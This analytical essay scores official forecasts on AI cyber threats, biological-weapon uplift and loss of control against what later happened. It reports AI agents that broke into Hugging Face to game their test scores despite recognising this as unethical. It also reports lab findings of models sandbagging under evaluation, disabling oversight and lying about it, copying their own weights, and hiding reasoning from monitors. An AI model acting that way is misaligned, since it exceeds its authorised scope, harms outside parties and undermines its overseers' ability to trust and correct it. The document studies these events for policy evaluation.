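| May 2025 | The most significant development will be AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws | Highly likely |
| May 2025 | AI hacking tools will spread to a wider range of attackers | Highly likely |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag | Realistic possibility |
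| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely |

In January 2024 the NCSC also estimated how much AI would add to what each kind of attacker could already do. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and other ways of tricking people, because they started from a low base. Organised criminals and moderately capable states would gain in the same area and in working through stolen data. Only the most capable states had a realistic possibility of real gains in writing malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

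The NCSC was slightly inconsistent about who would benefit. In its table, it gave novices "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits, but a few paragraphs later it wrote that any limited uplift in that area was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable.

In 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would primarily help attackers to deceive people, and it foresaw little development in finding and exploiting software flaws. By May 2025 it expected the biggest development there. It still thought that only highly capable states would realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial or openly available models, and skilled criminals to sell AI tools as a service to less skilled ones. The NCSC wrote that the new assessment built on the old one, but didn't point out that it had reversed its ranking of deception and software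 exploitation.

The forecasts in these assessments don't all end when the titles suggest. The January 2024 assessment covers "the next two years", to January 2026, but one of its forecasts is for the next eighteen months and many are "to 2025". Its reassurance about more advanced uses applies only "before 2025", so it expired after eleven months. A company that read it as a two-year forecast would have relied on it for more than a year too long.

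That assessment also stated a condition, which official reassurances usually don't. The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and warned that a breakthrough could change its view of malware and previously unknown software flaws. Readers therefore knew when to stop relying on the forecast, though the NCSC didn't define a significant breakthrough. In May 2025 the NCSC dropped the assumption and wrote instead, "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, that means a 55 to 75 percent chance of a development the NCSC had not foreseen.

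### Turning a judgement into a claim that can be scored

The NCSC's main reassurance in May 2025 was its judgment that the "development" of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was "unlikely to 2027".

The probability is the easiest to set. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, so 30 percent is a fair single figure. The date requires a choice, since "to 2027" could mean the beginning or end of that year. The end is better because readers will probably rely on the reassurance until then.

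The event is the hardest part to define. "Development" could mean a demonstration in a laboratory or an attack on a real victim, and the NCSC didn't define "advanced". One reasonable version is "There is a 30 percent chance that, by 31 December 2027, AI will break into a real organisation's network and run its own commands on computers there, with nobody directing it during the attack, and that an independent investigator will confirm this." Someone else might also require the AI to steal something, and could then reach a different result from the same facts.

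Once the claim has this form, a scoring rule can score the forecast against the outcome. But one score is weak evidence about the forecaster, because events with a 30 percent chance still happen three times in ten. If the NCSC called twenty things unlikely, meaning a chance of about 30 percent, about six should happen. If fifteen did, its forecasts would be far too reassuring, and if none did, they would probably be too alarmist.

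### What the assessments got right

Both of the reassurances that have expired seem to have held. The best evidence is indirect and comes from simulated networks on which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that no model had succeeded on one of these networks, Cooling Tower, before April 2026, when a new model did so in three of ten attempts. If AI had fully automated hacking by 2025, it would be surprising for every model to fail this test until April 2026. The result can't rule out that a state secretly had something better.

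The NCSC was also right that AI would mostly improve existing methods. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The danger was that attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale.

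Its best forecast was about software flaws. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC had singled out software flaws eleven months before the appearance of the model that made them front-page news.

The forecasts the NCSC was surest of are the hardest to check. In January, it called it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, a press release for its 2024 annual review, stated as fact that criminals were using AI to do this, but gave no measurement. The NCSC's 2026 review counted 1,831 reported attacks in the year to August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware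 will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*. Those totals don't show how many attackers used AI or what they would have done without it. When Horne spoke in November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws.

Counting successes would give the NCSC too much credit, because some of these judgements could hardly have failed. Five of the seven probability terms in the summary of the May 2025 assessment are "almost certain", and one of those five is attached to the claim that insufficient cyber security will give attackers more opportunity. The riskier forecast about fully automated attacks does not appear in the summary.

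### What came sooner than expected

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, with a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

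Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to find out how large the jump was. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the sceptics who had argued that the two models were level had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview.

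The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, which is heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better at judging which flaws were real and serious.

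None of this directly contradicts the May 2025 assessment, because the NCSC had not forecast how fast AI would improve. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, a similar model would otherwise have arrived around November 2026, well before the end of the period the NCSC assessed.

The trend was also getting steeper. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI acknowledges that such tests are an imperfect guide to real damage, but a two-year forecast can't be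 expected to stay current when the estimated growth rate changes this much in three months.

The NCSC was least accurate about who would develop the most advanced cyber capability. In 2024 it pointed to powerful states, which might hold enough malware to train an AI model. Two years later, the model causing widespread concern belonged to a commercial developer, and the first large recorded effect was that software companies fixed their products faster. The NCSC had expected AI to help defenders too, but in 2024 it said more work was needed to understand how much.

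### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

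OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but carried on. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, then lost interest after finding little that helped them cheat.

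The investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week of events. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their findings, but the investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

About 14 months after the assessment, AI broke into a real company and ran commands there with no person directing it. Outsiders confirmed this the following month, and it counts under the scoreable claim above. The NCSC had also written that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", but none were in the loop during this attack. The reassurance has therefore failed, although the NCSC had given the event roughly a 30 percent chance, and a single occurrence doesn't show that the estimate was bad.

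There are two reasonable objections to this verdict. First, the agents didn't achieve their goal, so a strict reader could deny that the attack was end-to-end. Second, the NCSC was writing about what attackers could build, and an accident inside one of the world's best-equipped AI companies doesn't prove that a criminal could do the same thing at will. According to a news report by Tom Quinn, AISI's tests of Mythos Preview couldn't establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Someone who accepts these objections would consider the forecast unresolved until the end of 2027.

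Whichever verdict is right, the NCSC had not considered this kind of event. The columns of its 2024 table are groups of people, sorted by their skill as attackers, and one row gives their intent. The October 2023 paper defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". Neither covers an AI agent that breaks into a company to get a better test score. The NCSC did discuss insecure AI systems in May 2025, but as something hostile people could exploit.

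The government came closest to foreseeing the Hugging Face attack in October 2023, when it wrote that there would almost certainly be unanticipated risks, including some caused by AI systems being unpredictable. That was correct, but it gave security teams nothing specific to prepare for. Specialists in AI risk had not expected the attack either. One of the three investigators titled her account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

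### New forecasts to 2028

The NCSC's forecasts are unusually easy to check, but it leaves most of the checking to readers. Its May 2025 assessment did not score the forecasts in the previous one. In autumn 2026 it published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The NCSC says this examines current trends and makes projections to 2028, but its description does not mention a review of the forecasts for 2025 and 2027.

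The NCSC's public tone changed a great deal during the year. In April, after the Mythos announcement, Horne said he did not consider AI a national security threat "at present" because new models were "not finding new attacks", according to Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, said of AI's effect on cyber security, "The timeline is not years, it is months." By December the NCSC was writing about "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability".

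Horne's reasoning had barely changed. In April he took comfort from the fact that AI was only exposing more of the old weaknesses, and in November he gave the same fact as the reason for his warning. The October 2023 paper had also said that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. That is accurate, and many readers will find it soothing, but it leaves out how large the amplified risk will be.

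In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The yardstick helps only if people repeat the wording exactly, and they often didn't. The headline of Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) uses "likely", which raises the implied chance that no such attack happens from 10–20 percent to 25–45 percent. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) keeps "highly likely" but changes "by 2028" to "before 2028". The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, describes Britain as "facing" AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years and gives no probability.

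Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister who presented the previous assessment in May 2025, did much the same. Tech Monitor reported him as saying it showed that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. The assessment had put the probability at 95 percent or more, so stating it as a certainty does little harm.

It is less clear that the warning led to timely preparation. McFadden spoke 18 months before the NCSC announced £70 million for a national centre that will use AI to find weaknesses, and £60 million for the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. A year after his speech, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had still not become law, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Ministers also cited Mythos and AISI's test of it in an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats, while the US government briefly restricted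 models of that class. Much of the exposure comes from old systems that organisations have put off replacing for years to save money, and many of these systems will still be running when the 2027 forecast expires.

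## Statements that current models add little to biological risk

Britain's cyber assessments gave end dates for their forecasts. On biological weapons, researchers and AI companies have mostly hedged by using the present tense instead, saying that current models add little to what a malicious person could already do. They measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what someone could do with other tools, such as a search engine. Two studies published within a week of each other in January 2024 provided the first experimental support for the claim that current models add little.

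### The RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, reports an experiment in which teams of three played terrorists and other malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

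Plans from teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the chatbots' "capability frontier as assistive tools". "Currently" meant the summer of 2023, about six months before RAND published the claim. They also wrote that they had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task lay, which a reader would need to know to judge how long the reassurance might last.

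For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. In sessions of up to five hours, participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat.

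The biologists who used GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students who used it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift". Nobody in either study did laboratory work.

### What a small trial can rule out

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if, when the treatment does nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. A result can fall short of that threshold because the treatment does nothing or because the trial had too few participants to detect a real effect. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects that fit the data, helps to distinguish the two. RAND's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better.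 An extra 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan's score by more than a fifth. RAND's data are therefore consistent with the chatbot making plans worse, making no difference or making them noticeably better.

The people on a team mattered more than the chatbot. RAND added three teams with unusual mixes of skills and gave each team a chatbot. Two of these teams had little experience of biology or chatbots, and they wrote two of the three worst plans. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and wrote the best plan, but it succeeded mostly because its members read published papers. One of the two chatbots also refused many questions, so the study partly measured safeguards.

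OpenAI was more open about this problem. It wrote that a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects. It also set a stricter standard for each comparison, because making many comparisons raises the risk of false alarms. In a footnote, it said that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Choosing the one favourable comparison afterwards would have been poor practice. But "at most" puts a ceiling on the uplift, and a trial that can detect only very large effects can't establish a low ceiling.

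OpenAI also argued that standard statistical methods are a poor fit for testing dangerous abilities, because they mainly guard against finding an effect that isn't there, and missing a real one may do far more harm.

Both studies had better grounds for reassurance than their significance tests. Mouton and colleagues noted that a database of nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years contained only 36 with biological weapons, and that the median death toll was zero. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easy to find online. Since attacks are still rare, it inferred that would-be attackers probably lacked something else, such as access to a laboratory or the skill to work in one. That argument doesn't depend on how many people took part in a trial, but it would weaken if AI began to supply the skill.

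### How the results reached policymakers

RAND included the study in its newsletter "for policy people" under the title *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND's report and press release concluded that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might be an overstatement because the study covered only planning. The word "currently" had also been dropped from the sentence he quoted. RAND's Mouton was more careful, telling reporters that failure today did not rule out success later, according to DailyAI.

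The missing word mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers can't recall or add safeguards to copies already downloaded. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of these models but not to restrict them yet. The agency had little experimental evidence. When OpenAI published its trial, it knew of only one earlier study that compared a chatbot with existing resources, which was RAND's.

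Neither trial had found clear uplift, so waiting was defensible. But a finding about 2023 chatbots is a weak basis for a decision about open-weight models released in 2024, which people may still be using in 2030.

In December 2025 RAND published a paper by different authors with nearly the opposite message. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security. They reported that three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, had given accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus. However, they tested the models by asking them questions and did not compare people who had AI with people who didn't, so they did not measure how much the guidance would add to what people could do without AI.

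McKelvey had also helped write *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a Nature article that RAND reposted in February 2025. A legislator who searches RAND's website can find support for either view, and the older study has no note of when its conclusion stopped applying.

### The companies change their ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic both use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will act. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires stronger safeguards both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. Under that rule, a small trial that finds no significant uplift is not enough to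 exempt a model from the stronger safeguards.

In February 2025, thirteen months after the "at most a mild uplift" statement, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports. In the system card, the document on testing that a company publishes with a new model, OpenAI rated the tool's biological risk below High because it could help experts but not yet novices. But several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and the company expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

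OpenAI judged that its next models, o3 and o4-mini, still fell short of High. In June it expected some of o3's successors to reach that level but gave no timeframe, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). This warning was undated, like the reassurances of 2016. OpenAI also began to act before its models reached the threshold. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes putting safeguards in place while the company was still planning laboratory studies of novices.

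Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May, although it did not know whether the model required them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these safeguards, but that the company thought models in the near future might. Anthropic reserved the right to relax them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's internal trials had shown notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, though earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

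In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice to cause severe harm. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found the agent roughly level with o3 except on work that involved searching many sources. On ten hard questions of that sort, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Other experts thought the agent would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

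OpenAI justified the rating by pointing out that recent improvements each looked minor but added up. Repeated present-tense hedges can miss this, because a company that compares each model only with the one before can truthfully report a small change every time and still reach a dangerous level of capability. An OpenAI employee wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that the company couldn't say for sure that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

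Neither company had shown that its earlier statements were wrong. In 2024 they offered reassurance because they had found no clear effect, but by mid-2025 they were adding safeguards because they could not rule out the risk. These safeguards also hinder people with honest purposes, because useful research can look very much like an attempt to do harm and a filter will sometimes block both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom.

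### The reassurance moves to a higher threshold

By 2026 both companies routinely treated their leading models as a biological risk. The table gives their judgements in order.

| Date | Model | The company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4 | At most a mild uplift |
| February 2025 | deep research | Below High, but on the cusp |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards, need for them undetermined |
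| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help with known weapons, judged below the threshold for new ones |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, all three versions | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Able to help with known weapons, below the threshold for new ones |

OpenAI introduced the High rating for one unusual product and repeated its precautionary wording for GPT-5. In 2026 it extended the rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, its first "Instant" model to receive it, and then to every version of GPT-5.6.

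Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In June and July 2026 the company said it was treating Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 models, as a precaution. In September it went further and judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

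This is nearly the opposite of what RAND and OpenAI reported in January 2024, although it concerns much newer models and a different test. The companies still offer reassurance about current models, but it is now about new weapons and expert help, and it has become less firm. In June Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it held the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

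Readers could easily miss that the threshold has changed, because successive system cards repeat the phrase "does not cross the threshold". The older wording is also still used for less capable models. Also in June, Anthropic called the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 "limited" for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and again said this was uncertain.

### Trials of novices

The best evidence for the reassuring side is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks that together served as a harmless model of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters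 switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people who used AI thought less of its help, and people who couldn't use it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

There were signs of a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely, a conclusion that RAND and OpenAI could not draw in 2024.

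The trial was still a weak test of the complete sequence. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have failed to detect the effect about two times in three. The participants also had a ready-made laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials in secret, so the low success rates probably understate how hard a real attempt would be.

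Zhang and colleagues tested novices at a computer in the same period and got a very different result. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available. Nearly 90 percent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

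These results are compatible if AI had removed much of the difficulty of knowing what to do, but much less of the difficulty of doing it. A minister who heard about only one of the trials could draw the wrong conclusion. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a beginner could have made something dangerous in 2025, while the computer trial better indicates what would happen if someone got around the practical obstacles, for example by hiring a skilled technician or using an automated laboratory.

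The laboratory trial also bears on the precautions taken in 2025, because its participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that May under safeguards it wasn't sure were necessary. The results suggest that Opus 4 did not turn many novices into competent virologists. But they appeared in February 2026, nine months after the model's release, and a company can't wait that long for evidence on every model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. They also wrote that biosecurity policy could not be "a static determination based on current models".

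### Designing a new virus

In March 2025 the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* examined specialised AI tools for biological design rather than chatbots. The committee considered three possible misuses: designing molecules such as toxins, making an existing pathogen more harmful, and designing a virus from scratch. It found that tools could already help to design molecules, but that no available tool could design a new virus. It formally concluded only that AI tools could not currently be used to design and build a transmissible agent with epidemic or pandemic potential. The committee attributed this to a lack of good data and a poor understanding of what makes a virus dangerous.

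In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small phage that biologists have studied for decades, and the resulting genomes differed from any known in nature. Some of the designs worked when the team built them.

Whether this work refutes the committee depends on which of its two statements is meant. It does not contradict the formal conclusion about pandemics, because a phage cannot infect people. Writing a small genome that functions in bacteria is also much easier than predicting how a virus would spread through a human population, which was the main difficulty the committee identified.

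The broader statement, that no tool could design a new virus, fares worse, because a bacteriophage is a virus and these were new. One defense of the committee is that the designs were variations on a known phage and not truly designed from scratch. InnovATEBIO's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence* raises the same doubt about whether the method only speeds up what evolution does anyway or goes beyond it. Read literally, though, the statement was out of date within six months. It may have been wrong on the day it appeared, because the team adapted AI models that were already public when the committee published its report.

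Some readers made the opposite mistake. The headline of a Washington Post opinion article, *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn't prepared for that*, omits that the virus infects only bacteria. That is as misleading as quoting "AI cannot design a new virus" without the words about pandemics.

The Academies protected their reassurance against becoming outdated better than RAND did. In the headline of their news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), they also said that monitoring and mitigation would be needed. The committee also recommended deciding in advance which developments should prompt which responses, an approach that *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) presents as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Because the committee based its case on missing data, it would have an obvious reason to reconsider if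 such data appeared.

The Congressional Research Service still gives Congress a cautious account in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated in November 2026. The report states that AI can increase a person's knowledge or skills in biology, but that AI-generated designs may not be viable and may pose no risk. It also cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening would not detect.

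Federal policy now concentrates on the step between a design and a physical virus. On 5 November 2026 the White House told everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the order. This precaution makes sense whether AI adds a lot or a little to the risk, so it doesn't depend on a forecast. But it applies only to people with federal funding. Earlier that year a group of scientists, biotechnology developers and AI companies had asked Congress to require order screening by law, and Congress has not yet done so.

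## Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

Companies have mostly used the present tense to reassure people about biological weapons, and the International AI Safety Report has done the same for loss of control. Its editions of May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 told governments that current systems lacked the abilities to cause it. They cover the danger in much the same way, so readers can compare the passages and see which judgements changed.

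### Who writes it

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), drew on 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition drew on 96 experts, and the second on more than 100.

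The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, and the British government agreed that the writers would have complete independence. The writers don't recommend policies, and where experts disagree, they record the disagreement without trying to settle it. The report therefore lists opinions on loss of control but doesn't give a probability.

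### The passages compared

| Edition | Current systems | Expert opinion on likelihood | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Risk "appears negligible" | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe | No agreed way to estimate it |
| January 2025 | Not capable of undermining human control | Implausible; likely; or of modest likelihood but severe | "Next several years" |
| October 2025 | Some models detect tests | Not covered | Not covered |
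| November 2025 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| February 2026 | Early signs of relevant abilities, below the level needed | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention | Uncertain |

The evidence in May 2024 was mostly theoretical. In some mathematical models, an AI agent with almost any goal does better if it gathers resources and avoids being switched off. Bengio pointed out that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas real developers have a lot of influence over what their systems pursue. A few observations came from real systems. For example, language models agreed with users regardless of the truth because users rewarded agreement.

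*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, added test results. An outside evaluator had found that OpenAI's o1 model had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning the pursuit of a goal by evading human oversight. The report called the advance modest. It also came closer to making a forecast than any other edition. It said AI was unlikely to gain the abilities needed for loss of control within the next several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out.

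That forecast has all four parts of a complete reassurance: a danger, a time horizon, a level of confidence and a condition. But "several years" has no end date, and the International AI Safety Report said only that the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. It did not estimate how likely extremely rapid progress was, which a minister needs to know to judge how reassuring the forecast is.

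The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front. The model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the writers assessed the risks, an unusually prompt warning that a present-tense hedge might be going out of date.

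By October 2025 the writers had decided that one edition a year was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, said that models which reason step by step had been a recent development in January and were now "background infrastructure". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, described experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, for example by scoring lower than they could. They thought this might raise the risk of losing control of AI after its release. But they cited research which found that such abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in normal use, and stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories.

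*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) covered safeguards and did not revisit the likelihood of loss of control, but one of its findings is relevant to that likelihood. Developers can read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but if they use what they find to train the model, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still misbehave.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described more laboratory results. Some models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

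The International AI Safety Report also explained what AI systems of the time lacked. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, so they would have struggled to keep copies of themselves running. Loss of control would also require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world, and according to the report, no system of the time could do this. These details are more useful than a bare statement that the risk is absent, because readers can watch for each missing ability.

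### New evidence and new phrasing

The International AI Safety Report moved from "negligible" risk to "early signs" of dangerous abilities in response to new evidence. In 2024 the evidence was little more than mathematical models and scattered cases, but by 2026 it included repeated experiments with leading models. AI models' awareness of being tested also went from a theoretical concern to something that developers and outside evaluators regularly observed.

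Other changes have no such explanation. Between May 2024 and January 2025, the International AI Safety Report changed its description of how experts in the middle group saw loss of control, from a "low-likelihood" risk to a "modest-likelihood" one. It cited no survey showing that anyone had changed their mind, and it did not define either phrase numerically.

The 2026 edition describes two groups of experts instead of three. Earlier editions reported that some experts thought loss of control was likely. The 2026 edition reports that some think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it would be so severe, a description that someone could accept whether they put the chance at 2 percent or 80 percent. It would be surprising if everyone in the "likely" group had become less worried during a year in which the evidence mostly gave more reason to worry.

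The 2026 edition also dropped the time horizon. The January 2025 edition described disagreement about the next several years. Its key findings recorded that some experts thought dangers such as loss of control were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years. The 2026 section on loss of control describes the timing only as uncertain and omits the conditional forecast. Another chapter adds scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to dramatic acceleration, but readers must work out for themselves what each would mean for loss of control.

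The 2024 and 2025 summaries reported a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the abilities to pose a loss of control risk. In a smaller change, the 2026 report stated this as fact and did not mention a consensus. The point may have seemed too obvious to need support, or the agreement may have weakened. The report also told policymakers that current systems do not pose "immediate" loss of control risks. If the systems lack the necessary abilities, the word "immediate" is unnecessary, and it makes a clear claim about the present sound like a vague one about the near future.

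All three statements about current systems appear to have held, since nobody is known to have lost control of an AI system with no clear way to regain it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave up when they found little of use to them, so that episode falls well short of the definition. But it does make one remark from February look dated. The International AI Safety Report had observed that when models behaved in such ways, they did so in laboratory settings and usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

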